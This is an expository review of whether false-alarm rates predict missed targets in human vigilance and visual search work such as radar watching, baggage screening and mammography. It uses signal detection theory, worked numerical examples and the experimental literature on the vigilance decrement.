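# Do False-Alarm Rates Predict Detection Performance in Human Vigilance and Monitoring Tasks?

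## Why false reports are used to judge how well people detect problems

Many jobs consist of watching or searching for something that is rarely there. Radar operators, airport baggage screeners, radiologists who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and people who review the outputs of AI systems all do such work. They can overlook a real problem or report one that does not exist. Overlooked problems usually stay hidden, at least for a while, whereas a false report is discovered as soon as somebody checks it. Supervisors therefore have a count of the false reports but hardly any count of the overlooked problems, and they may be tempted to use false reports as a proxy (an easily observed stand-in) for overlooked problems. Whether that works depends a good deal on what they compare.

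### Watching and searching

Psychologists study this kind of work with two types of laboratory task. In a vigilance task, a person watches a display for a long time and responds to a rare event. The best-known example grew out of a problem in the Second World War. Observers using British airborne radar missed German submarines more often as their watch went on, despite long training and good reason to try hard. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943 and recreated the observers' working conditions in a laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes his test, in which a thin line moved around a white background like a clock hand and observers had to notice when it made a double jump. *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, a Gizmodo article, says double jumps came about 12 times in half an hour. If the hand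 moved once a second, that is roughly one movement in 150.

The session lasted two hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the work of tank crews, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. On Mackworth's clock, the correct response is nearly always to do nothing, and a false alarm is a response to an ordinary single step.

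In a visual search task, a person looks at one image at a time and decides whether it contains a target. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, used a typical version in which each display held 24 letters turned at various angles. The observer pressed one button if there was a T among the Ls and another if there was not. Of the 180 displays, 18 contained a T, so the prevalence (the share of items that contain a target) was 10 percent. Search tasks outside the laboratory have the same form. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream improves search* gives the examples of a radiologist looking for a tumour in a scan, a screener looking for a weapon in a bag, and the operator of an underwater vehicle looking for mines on the sea floor.

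Reviewers must give a verdict on every image, so one who has stopped paying attention still leaves a complete record. That record may be a long run of "absent" answers, which looks the same as the record of a careful reviewer who had nothing to find.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Each item either contains a target or does not, and the reviewer either reports it or passes it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are from an invented example in which a reviewer examines 1,000 items, 10 of which contain a target.

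| | Reviewer reports a target | Reviewer passes the item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target present** | 8 hits | 2 misses | 10 |
| **No target** | 50 false alarms | 940 correct rejections | 990 |

The hit rate is the share of real targets that the reviewer reports, here 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The miss rate is the remaining 20 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of target-free items that the reviewer reports, here 50 out of 990, or about 5 percent.

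This reviewer's false-alarm rate was only 5 percent, but 50 of the 58 reports, or 86 percent, were false. Targets were so rare that false alarms on 5 percent of the 990 harmless items far outnumbered the 8 hits. If half of the 1,000 items had contained targets, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have produced 400 hits and 25 false alarms, and only about 6 percent of the reports would have been false. Supervisors often notice the share of reports that turn out to be false, but that share depends heavily on prevalence and is much less informative about the reviewer than the false-alarm rate.

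In breast screening, a reader can meet a quality target even when more than nine in ten of their positive calls are false. Selby, Sedki and colleagues (2023), in *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, reviewed the quality guidelines of screening organisations. One target was for 3 to 8 percent of positive mammograms to lead to a cancer diagnosis.

### What a supervisor can and cannot see

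The hypothetical reviewer's supervisor has only part of the table. Someone checks the 58 reports and finds 8 real targets and 50 false alarms, but nobody checks the 942 items the reviewer passed.

Missed targets among the passed items hardly change the false-alarm rate. It is 50 out of 992 if there are none and 50 out of 972 if there are 20, about 5 percent either way. The hit rate changes much more, from 100 percent with no missed targets to 8 out of 28, or 29 percent, with 20. When targets are rare, ordinary follow-up of reports is therefore enough to estimate the false-alarm rate closely, but the hit rate could still be almost anything.

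When an airport screener judges that a bag may contain a prohibited item, colleagues search it by hand and usually test it for traces of explosives, as Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) explain in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Bags that the screener passes do not get this check, so managers don't learn which threats were missed. Neither do the screeners. Peltier and Becker note that people who search for real threats cannot know when, or how often, they have missed one. Many airports try to get this information by inserting pictures of threats into the X-ray images, partly because, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, real threats are too rare to give screeners feedback on their detection.

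In breast screening, some missed cancers are discovered, but late and in small numbers. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious returns for further tests within the programme. If the reader overlooks a cancer, it may appear before the next screening round and is then called an interval cancer. The targets that Selby and colleagues collected allow fewer than 0.75 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the first year after screening and fewer than 1.25 in the second. For a reader of 2,000 mammograms, that means at most about four cases in two years, and some of those tumours will have grown only after the screening. At a recall rate of 5 percent, the same 2,000 mammograms produce 100 recalls, so the recall rate is easier to use for judging readers. All 11 breast-screening guidelines in the review use the recall rate as a quality measure, 7 use interval cancers, and only 2 use the rate of missed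 cancers itself.

False reports are easy to count, but they may not show how well people detect problems. Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019), in *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, observe that programmes often judge performance by target recall rates even though it is unclear how those targets relate to cancer detection.

False alarms are often easier to identify than misses, but this depends on what happens after each verdict, and the reverse can be true. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals, where misses were easier to identify. Patients whose pneumonia the radiologist overlooks get worse and come back, so the researchers could count a miss whenever a patient returned with a pneumonia diagnosis within 10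 days. Patients with a positive diagnosis receive antibiotics and recover, and afterwards it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia.

### A sign of effort or a sign of poor judgement?

Suppose that a supervisor has only the false alarms to go on. Is a high number good news or bad?

On one view, false alarms are a sign that someone is looking. A screener who has stopped watching the screen and lets every bag through raises none. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research since Mackworth, Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out that an observer who looks away, dozes off or daydreams will respond less often, and so make fewer hits and fewer false alarms. They also recount that at a 1961 symposium the British psychologist Donald Broadbent pointed to laboratory studies, and similar results from the Royal Navy, in which false reports rose and fell with correct detections.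 Breast screening has adopted some of this thinking. One of the recall targets in the review by Selby and colleagues is 5 to 14 percent, and a lower limit makes sense only if a reader can recall too few women.

The rival view is that false alarms are a sign of poor judgement. A baggage screener who mistakes a hair dryer for a weapon may just as easily mistake a weapon for a hair dryer. Early evidence supports this view too. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock like Mackworth's and also pressed a button at occasional flashes of light. On average, when they responded quickly to the light, they were also best at detecting the clock's signals and avoiding false reports. Some standard tests of attention use the same assumption in their scoring. In the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, for example, a person presses a key as soon as a stimulus appears, and Hemmerich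 and colleagues list the number of false alarms among its measures of declining vigilance, along with the number of very slow responses.

The views conflict because a false alarm can have more than one cause. Signal detection theory separates two of them, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from non-targets. The criterion is how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target. Someone with a conservative criterion reports only the clear cases, while someone with a liberal one also reports the doubtful cases. A person who becomes more liberal finds more targets but raises more false alarms, and someone who reported every item would have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100 percent. A person whose sensitivity improves can find more targets while raising fewer false alarms. Sterchi and colleagues conclude that two people with the same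 ability can have quite different hit rates and false-alarm rates.

A stricter criterion is easy to confuse with a better ability to tell signals from non-signals. At the 1961 symposium, one participant reported that with daily practice observers made more correct detections and fewer false ones, and supposed that Broadbent would attribute this to a stricter criterion. Broadbent disagreed because a stricter criterion would have reduced correct detections, so the observers must have become better at telling signals from non-signals.

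Lapses also make these rates harder to interpret. A lapse is an item on which the person's response does not depend on what was shown, for example because they were looking away or thinking about something else. If people stay silent during lapses, their hit and false-alarm rates both fall. If they press at random, they add false alarms that reflect neither effort nor a considered judgement. Klein and Feltmate warn that silent lapses are hard to distinguish in the data from a more conservative criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

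### Between people, over time and between conditions

"Do false alarms predict detections?" can mean three different things, and the answer to one question need not hold for the others. A manager who wants to rank reviewers needs to know whether people who raise more false alarms also find more targets. A manager who wants to notice when a reviewer's performance is declining needs to know whether the same person finds more targets at times when they raise more false alarms. Someone who designs shifts or procedures needs to know whether conditions that produce more false alarms also produce more detections.

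An invented example shows how false alarms can rise with detections within each person but not across people. A skilled reviewer finds 70 percent of targets with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent when cautious, and 80 percent with a rate of 2 percent when more willing to report. A weaker reviewer finds 55 percent with a rate of 5 percent when cautious, and 70 percent with a rate of 10 percent when more willing. Each reviewer finds more targets when raising more false alarms. Yet the weaker reviewer's false-alarm rate is always at least two and a half times the skilled reviewer's, and the weaker reviewer never finds more targets. A manager who concluded from either person's record that false alarms are a good sign, and so chose the reviewer with more of them, would choose the weaker one.

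Studies comparing people have had mixed results. *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021) found that radiologists in India generally detected fewer cases of tuberculosis than radiologists in the United States and also raised fewer false alarms. The paper suggests that working habits explain the difference, because doctors must avoid sending an overwhelming number of patients for testing where the disease is common, but want to catch every case before it spreads where it is rare. Individual radiologists' results varied widely but lay close to a single curve on which more detections came with more false alarms, as would be expected if the radiologists differed in criterion.

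Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. The hospitals assigned patients to radiologists more or less at random, so each radiologist saw about the same share of people who had pneumonia. Those who both diagnosed more and missed more must therefore have made more false diagnoses. SIEPR's *Missed diagnoses*, a summary from the Stanford institute where two of the researchers work, presents this as a reversal of the conventional wisdom that doctors who diagnose freely are erring on the side of caution and should miss fewer cases.

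A drop in one person's false alarms can mean different things over different timescales. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that false alarms tend to decline along with detections over a single long watch, so a drop in a reviewer's false alarms between the start and end of a shift may be a warning that the reviewer is also detecting fewer problems. False alarms can also drop over several days of practice, but in the case reported by the participant at the 1961 symposium, detections went up.

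Working conditions can change both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, even when the same people do the work. In baggage search, people report fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms when prevalence is low, for example 2 percent instead of 50 percent, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. People's beliefs about their own performance can also change both rates. In an experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants searched for cancers and received made-up feedback. Those who were told they were doing badly missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms, while their sensitivity hardly changed. A manager who compares two teams' false alarms may therefore be seeing a difference in how often targets appear or in what feedback each team received, even if both teams are equally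 good at telling targets from harmless items.

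## What signal detection theory predicts

In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), researchers later found that this was partly because some radiologists needed less evidence than others to call an image positive. Signal detection theory separates this readiness to report from sensitivity and predicts the hit rate and false-alarm rate for any combination of the two.

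### The equal-variance model

Signal detection theory assumes every item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence for a target. For a baggage screener, this might be how much a shape in the bag looks like a gun. The amount varies because items differ, attention fluctuates, and the nervous system is noisy. Items with a target produce more evidence on average than items without one, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds some cutoff.

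In the simplest version, the evidence from target-free items follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the evidence from targets follows another with the same spread but a higher average. The two rates are then

Hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

False-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Here d' ("d prime") is sensitivity, the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the reviewer cannot tell targets from non-targets. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between those averages to the cutoff, also in standard deviations. It is positive for a conservative reviewer and negative for a liberal one. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) is 84 percent and Φ(−1) is 16 percent.

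The average target lies d'/2 above the midpoint and the average target-free item lies d'/2 below it, so the formulas differ only in one sign.

The calculation also works backwards. The z-score of a rate is the value at which Φ equals that rate, so z(84%) is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov give

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The invented reviewer described earlier, with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, therefore has a d' of about 2.5 and a c of about 0.4.

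### Four causes of the same loss of detections

Suppose a reviewer starts with d' = 2 and c = 0.5, and their hit rate later falls from 69 to 50 percent. At least four different changes could produce this fall. The last two columns give the d' and c that an analyst would calculate from the hit and false-alarm rates.

| What changed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculated d' | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
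| Nothing yet | 69% | 6.7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Criterion rises to 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Silent lapses on 28% of items | 50% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Targets become fainter, cutoff stays put | 50% | 6.7% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| d' halves, c stays the same | 50% | 15.9% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A stricter criterion cuts false alarms by two thirds. Silent lapses cut false alarms by only 28 percent, because the reviewer loses the same share of hits and false alarms. The analyst would see the misleading mixture that Klein and Feltmate warned of, even though the reviewer still judges every item they attend to in the same way.

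If the targets become fainter, fewer of them exceed the cutoff, but the false-alarm rate stays the same because the harmless items haven't changed. A steady false-alarm rate therefore doesn't guarantee steady detection. The calculated c rises even though the reviewer demands as much evidence as before, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and the midpoint has moved.

In the last row, the cutoff drops from 1.5 standard deviations above the average harmless item to 1. This could happen if the reviewer noticed that targets had become harder to see and lowered the cutoff to compensate. *Beyond detection rate* (2025), a perspective article on vigilance research, gives the usual rule that a loss of sensitivity lowers detections and raises false alarms. This rule holds only if the cutoff also moves closer to the harmless items.

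Stanislaw and Todorov note that remedies designed to correct a shift in factory inspectors' criterion would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had declined instead.

Lapses need not be silent either. If a person lapses on a share λ of items and reports a target on a share g of those, the false-alarm rate becomes

(1 − λ) × (false-alarm rate when attentive) + λ × g

Lapses lower the false-alarm rate if g is below the attentive false-alarm rate and raise it if g is above. If the reviewer in the example had reported a target on 20 percent of lapsed items, lapses on 39 percent of items would have lowered the hit rate to 50 percent and raised the false-alarm rate to 11.9 percent.

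With lapses and guesses included, the model has four unknowns: sensitivity, criterion, lapse rate and guess rate. A hit rate and a false-alarm rate provide only two numbers, and in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley conclude that such data cannot identify all four unknowns. They therefore used items of known strength. Participants saw four three-digit numbers at a time and judged which of two distributions the numbers came from. An attentive person should make most errors when the average of the numbers is close to their cutoff, while someone who is guessing should make errors equally often at every value. A real reviewer's supervisor rarely knows how strong the evidence in each item was, so this method is hard to use on ordinary work records.

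### Two thresholds in visual search

The model so far treats each image as a single piece of evidence, but in a visual search people look at one object after another and also have to decide when to stop. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed a model with two thresholds, also called the multiple-decision model because the person makes a separate decision about each object. The reporting threshold is the amount of evidence a person needs to call the object they are looking at a target. The quitting threshold determines how long they search before answering "absent". Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe the model as a leading account of how search changes with prevalence.

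Quitting a search early lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, as a stricter reporting threshold does, but in different proportions. Take the search for a T among Ls described earlier, with 24 letters in each display. Suppose a person who looks at the T recognises it 90 percent of the time, and mistakes any given L for a T once in 500 looks. The figures below leave out the occasional lucky hit, in which someone mistakes an L for the target in a display that also contains a T.

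| How the person searches | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspects all 24 letters | 90% | 4.7% |
| Quits after 12 letters | 45% | 2.4% |
| Inspects all 24, with a stricter reporting threshold | 45% | 0.02% |

Quitting halfway roughly halves both rates, just as silent lapses on half the displays would. If the person instead lost as many hits by becoming stricter about what to report, false alarms would almost disappear, assuming that the evidence from each letter follows the equal-variance model. The d' calculated from the first two rows also falls from 3.0 to 1.9, although the person can tell a T from an L as well as before.

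This assumes that people who stop searching early always answer "absent". If someone stopped after 12 letters but guessed "present" on one in twenty displays where they had found nothing, their false-alarm rate would be about 7 percent, higher than for a complete search.

In many models of how people decide when to quit a search, they learn to search for longer when they are told about targets they missed. Such feedback is often unavailable outside the laboratory, and Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, suspected that people then use the time it takes to find targets as a guide. To test this, they tracked participants' eyes and secretly placed a target close to where the person was looking at a chosen moment. The average time to find targets affected when people quit, but the variability of those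 times did not. A reviewer who finds only the obvious targets, and finds them quickly, might therefore learn to stop too soon.

### Why the correlation between people can go either way

The same model shows when people who raise more false alarms should also find more targets. On the z-score scale, the two formulas become

z(hit rate) = d'/2 − c

z(false-alarm rate) = −d'/2 − c

Differences in c move both scores in the same direction, while differences in d' move them in opposite directions. The covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation, is

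Cov[z(hit rate), z(false-alarm rate)] = Var(c) − Var(d')/4

where Var is the variance between people. The terms that involve both d' and c cancel, so the result holds even if the more sensitive people also tend to be stricter or more lenient. The correlation is positive only if the standard deviation of c is more than half that of d'.

Modest changes in these spreads can reverse the sign of the correlation. If d' has a standard deviation of 0.6 between reviewers and is unrelated to c, the correlation between the two z-scores is 0.28 when c has a standard deviation of 0.4, zero when c's is 0.3, and −0.38 when c's is 0.2. Training that brings everyone to a similar level of skill would raise the correlation, while shared rules about what to report would lower it. A correlation found in one workforce may therefore not hold in another.

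The false-alarm rate can also correlate positively with hits but negatively with ability. In the example where the correlation with hits is 0.28, the z-score of the false-alarm rate correlates at −0.6 with d'. The reviewers who raise more false alarms find slightly more targets because they are readier to report, but on average they are clearly worse at telling targets from harmless items.

Statisticians who combine studies of medical tests use a very similar result. *Performance of methods for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy with few studies* credits Harbord and colleagues with a formula in which the covariance also depends on the variance of the threshold minus a quarter of the variance of accuracy. The formula uses log-odds instead of z-scores, and its sign is reversed because it uses the share of healthy people who test negative instead of the false-alarm rate.

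Differences in how often people silently lapse raise the correlation across people, because someone who lapses often has fewer hits and fewer false alarms. The covariance formula also applies to one person over many days, with the variances taken across days. A reviewer whose skill is stable but whose criterion drifts will show a positive correlation.

### How many detections a change in false alarms represents

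Even when the hit and false-alarm rates move together, they rarely move by the same amount. The ROC curve shows all the pairs of rates a person can reach by moving the criterion while sensitivity stays the same. Its slope is how many percentage points the hit rate changes for each percentage-point change in the false-alarm rate. These are some points on the curve for d' = 2.

| Criterion (c) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Slope |
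|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 2.3% | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 6.7% | 2.7 |
| 0 | 84% | 15.9% | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 93% | 30.9% | 0.37 |
| −1.0 | 98% | 50.0% | 0.14 |

The slope equals the height of the target curve at the cutoff divided by the height of the target-free curve there, because a small move of the cutoff adds or removes items of each kind in proportion to those heights. Stanislaw and Todorov call this ratio β and list it as an older measure of a person's readiness to report. In the equal-variance model, β = e^(d' × c).

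Where the curve is steep, a small change in false alarms can accompany a large change in detection. A reviewer who moves from c = 1 to c = 1.5 lowers the false-alarm rate by less than 2 percentage points but misses another 19 percent of the targets. Where the curve is flat, moving from c = −1 to c = −0.5 lowers the false-alarm rate by 19 points and the hit rate by only about 4. A flat stretch may explain why some breast-screening readers have reduced their false alarms with little apparent loss of detected cancers.

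When targets are rare, a reviewer raises many extra false alarms for each extra target found, even where the curve is steep. At a prevalence of 1 percent, there are 99 harmless items for every target. A reviewer near c = 0.5 who becomes slightly more liberal raises about 36 more false alarms for each additional target found, while one near c = −1 raises about 730 more.

Reviewers also have a reason to become stricter when targets are rare. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, a reviewer with d' = 2 and a prevalence of 1 percent would make the fewest errors with a criterion of c = 2.3, but would find only about 10 percent of the targets. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion would be c = 0, with a hit rate of 84 percent. A low false-alarm rate can therefore reflect what a reviewer believes about prevalence and how bad each kind of error is.

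### Where the equal-variance assumption fails

A single pair of rates cannot show whether the two curves really have the same spread. Researchers need several points from the ROC curve, which they can get by asking people how confident they are in each answer. They then plot z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate). If the spreads are equal, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. (This is a different slope from that of the ROC curve itself.)

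The line is much flatter in baggage screening, where Sterchi and colleagues found an average slope of 0.54 using confidence ratings from 122 professional screeners. The slope is the spread of the evidence from harmless bags divided by the spread of the evidence from bags with threats, so the evidence from bags with threats varied nearly twice as much. The researchers suggest this may be because some prohibited items are much harder to recognise than others.

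Ignoring this can make a change of criterion look like a loss of skill. In another of their experiments, Sterchi and colleagues asked 31 screeners to work as usual on some bags. On others, they were to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners hardly changed how often they reported a threat, and the researchers left them out. Among the rest, hits on familiar types of threat rose from 79 to 90 percent and false alarms rose from 9 to 25 percent. Their d' fell from 2.25 to 2.01, as if they had become worse at the task. Yet they took longer over each bag and looked at the threats about as often as before. The researchers also calculated

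d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

where s is the slope of the line. With s set to 0.6, this measure did not change significantly.

Unequal spreads also make false alarms change more for the same change in hits. In the earlier example, a stricter criterion that lowered hits from 69 to 50 percent reduced false alarms from 6.7 to 2.3 percent. With s = 0.6, the same drop in hits would reduce them to 1 percent. Raising hits to 84 percent would increase false alarms to 25 percent, rather than the 16 percent expected with equal spreads.

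The normal curves may be wrong as well. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, pooled the confidence ratings of 62 people looking for bombs in X-ray images. Two straight lines seemed to fit the resulting ROC curve better than the smooth curve of the normal model. A threshold theory predicts this shape. It assumes that a person either detects something or does not, with no degrees in between, and may then decide to stay silent despite a detection or to report a target without one. Sterchi and colleagues warn that pooling people's data can distort the curve's shape, but Hofer and Schwaninger also found significant departures from the normal model in several individuals. Under both theories, a person who becomes readier to report raises more false alarms and finds more targets, so the choice between them matters less for using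 false alarms as a proxy than it might seem.

### Small counts

All these predictions concern a person's true rates, which a supervisor can only estimate from counts. If false alarms are rare, the estimates are poor. Suppose that one reviewer has a true false-alarm rate of 1 percent and another has a rate of 2 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of target-free items each must review is

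(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

Laboratory sessions are often much shorter. In the search experiment described earlier, 162 of the 180 displays had no target. A person with an underlying false-alarm rate of 1 percent would have about a one in five chance of finishing those 162 displays without a false alarm.

By the same calculation, a supervisor would need about 340 target-free items before the change and as many after it to detect the stricter criterion, which lowers the false-alarm rate from 6.7 to 2.3 percent. Silent lapses cause a smaller drop, which would take about 2,500 items in each period to detect. Fainter targets do not change the false-alarm rate, so the supervisor could not detect them this way with any number of items.

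Chance also makes it harder to compare people. The 122 screeners who gave confidence ratings each saw 64 harmless bags and had an average false-alarm rate of 7 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If they all had the same true rate, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 3 points. Roughly two fifths of the variance between screeners could therefore be noise, and such noise weakens any correlation between false alarms and hits.

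A count of zero false alarms causes a further problem because the z-score of a zero rate is minus infinity. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common remedy, which is to replace the zero with half a false alarm. d' then depends on how many target-free items the person reviewed. Someone with a hit rate of 50 percent and no false alarms gets a d' of about 2.6 after 100 target-free items and about 3.3 after 1,000.

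*Beyond detection rate* warns that when false alarms are already close to zero, a stricter criterion and a loss of sensitivity become indistinguishable. An observer with sensitivity d' = 4 and criterion c = 1.5 finds 69 percent of targets and raises a false alarm on about one harmless event in 4,300. The hit rate falls to 50 percent if either c rises to 2 or d' falls to 3. The rise in c makes false alarms seven times rarer, while the fall in d' makes them nearly six times as common. But in a watch with 200 harmless events, the most likely number of false alarms is zero in all three cases.

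## Laboratory vigilance tasks: what happens to false alarms as detections fall

In most laboratory vigilance tasks for which researchers report both rates, false alarms fall along with detections. Researchers disagree about why. Observers may become stricter about what they report, get worse at telling targets from non-targets, or stop paying attention for part of the time. Many experiments cannot help settle this because, as Hemmerich and colleagues observe, vigilance researchers rely heavily on hit rates and reaction times.

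### Memory load and fast events

The disagreement goes back to 1963, when researchers began to apply signal detection theory to vigilance experiments. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers became stricter with time, although detections did not fall in that experiment. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity in people who watched a moving clock hand for brief pauses. Mackworth later found a possible reason for the difference. When people watched a series of flashes for slightly brighter ones, their sensitivity declined if the ordinary flashes came quickly, but not if they came slowly.

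In 1979 Raja Parasuraman sorted the published experiments by type of task and concluded that sensitivity falls only when two conditions are both met. The task must load memory by requiring the observer to compare each event with a remembered standard, and events must come at least once every 2.5 seconds or so. Even then, sensitivity might not fall.

Parasuraman also tested this in an experiment where people listened to sounds for three 15-minute blocks, at a rate of either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. In the version that loaded memory, the sounds were identical tones except for the targets, which were slightly louder, so listeners had to remember the usual loudness. In the other version, every sound was a burst of noise, and the targets had a tone hidden in them. Listeners rated their confidence after every sound, which gave Parasuraman several points on each ROC curve. Hits and false alarms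 fell in all four combinations of task and speed, but sensitivity fell only when the task loaded memory and the sounds came fast.

A supervisor who saw only the false alarms in this experiment would have been right to suspect that detections were falling, but could not have identified the one group that had become less able to hear the target, because false alarms fell in all four groups.

Later evidence suggested that losses of sensitivity were more widespread. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions. For each condition they divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of random variation. The average result was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and the great majority of conditions showed a loss. These figures are hard to translate into missed targets because the measure of variation excludes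 lasting differences between people, which can make a modest loss look large. In a 1977 review of older experiments, the psychologist John Swets had put the loss at about 20 percent of d' in cases where it was statistically significant.

Parasuraman's two conditions still mattered in the meta-analysis, but not as simply as he had proposed. When targets differed from non-targets in a physical property such as brightness, the predicted loss in tasks that loaded memory rose steeply with the event rate, to about 1.0 at the fastest rates. When targets were symbols, such as a particular digit, it rose with the event rate only in tasks that did not load memory.

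### Too few false alarms to measure sensitivity

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many of these losses could be measurement error. Modern vigilance tasks are often so short or so easy that observers raise hardly any false alarms even at the start. A stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms, but when false alarms are already near zero, only hits can fall noticeably. The stricter criterion then appears in the calculation as a loss of sensitivity.

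Suppose an observer with a true d' of 5 detects 90 percent of targets in the first half of a watch and 70 percent in the second, solely because the observer adopts a stricter criterion. Even in the first half, this observer would raise about one false alarm per 10,000 harmless events. If each half contains 200 harmless events, the observer will almost certainly raise no false alarms in either. Replacing each zero with half a false alarm, the usual correction, gives a calculated d' of 4.1 in the first half and 3.3 in the second, although the observer's ability has not changed.

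A' ("A prime"), another popular measure, has a similar fault. It estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A' fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though true sensitivity stayed the same. With a d' of 3, for example, raising c from 0.5 to 1 lowers A' from 0.95 to 0.92. This drop is larger than the one from 0.905 to 0.886 that their own laboratory reported in 2020 as a significant loss of sensitivity. See and colleagues' meta-analysis included studies that used A', and averaging studies does not remove an error they share.

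Thomson and colleagues also ran an experiment designed to produce more false alarms. Participants saw a new word every 1.3 seconds and responded when it named a four-legged animal. For one group, a tenth of the words were lures that named other animals, such as "lobster" or "canary", and these appeared as often as the targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers calculated it from responses to all the words, but not when they used only the targets and lures. In the second analysis, the criterion still became stricter.

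In *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (2017), Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues defended the older view that observers lose sensitivity during a watch, though they accepted that observers also become stricter. They pointed out that a near-absence of false alarms distorts measures of the criterion as well as measures of sensitivity, so it doesn't favor either explanation. The example above supports this point, since the true c rises from 1.2 to 2.0 but the calculated c rises only from 0.8 to 1.1. They also objected to the use of lures, because with three kinds of word there are three sensitivities to measure, and an observer might use one cutoff between neutral words and lures and another between lures and targets. Finally, they cited physiological evidence that blood flow to the brain slows during a watch, more so in tasks that load memory, which would be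 consistent with a real decline in ability.

The same five researchers then repeated the word experiment in a laboratory with 130 students, and the results fit poorly with their position. *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018) reports that hits fell over the 12 minutes, though they partly recovered towards the end. False alarms also fell, both with and without lures, but d' and A' rose. By these measures, the students became better at telling four-legged animals from everything else, even though they missed more of the animals. Practice may explain the improvement. False alarms and detections can therefore both fall while ability improves.

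Observers may not be adopting a stricter criterion. In the equal-variance model, an observer with a criterion (c) above zero rejects some items whose evidence is more typical of targets than of harmless items. In 1998 Balakrishnan analysed vigilance data without the technical assumptions of signal detection theory and concluded that observers are not biased towards either answer, even when targets are rare and the watch is long. Balakrishnan suggested that the rarity of targets might instead change how widely the evidence varies, or the rule by which people decide that they have seen enough. The distinction matters a good deal for theories of the vigilance decrement but less for counting false alarms, because Balakrishnan was trying to explain the same low hit and false-alarm rates.

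### Separating lapses from judgement

Researchers can separate lapses from the other causes by varying the strength of the signal. In one task, people see two small marks on a screen and respond if the gap between them is larger than a standard they have learned. The share of "yes" responses, plotted against the size of the gap, forms an S-shaped curve. If people become stricter, the whole curve moves sideways. If they lose sensitivity, it becomes less steep. If they lapse more often and stay silent, the top of the curve comes down, because someone who is not attending misses even the largest gaps. If they guess "yes" during lapses, the bottom of the curve rises.

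McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used these curves to compare the first and last four minutes of a watch by 99 young adults. They found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses in the last four minutes. An online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, also found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but only weak evidence of a loss of sensitivity. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses.

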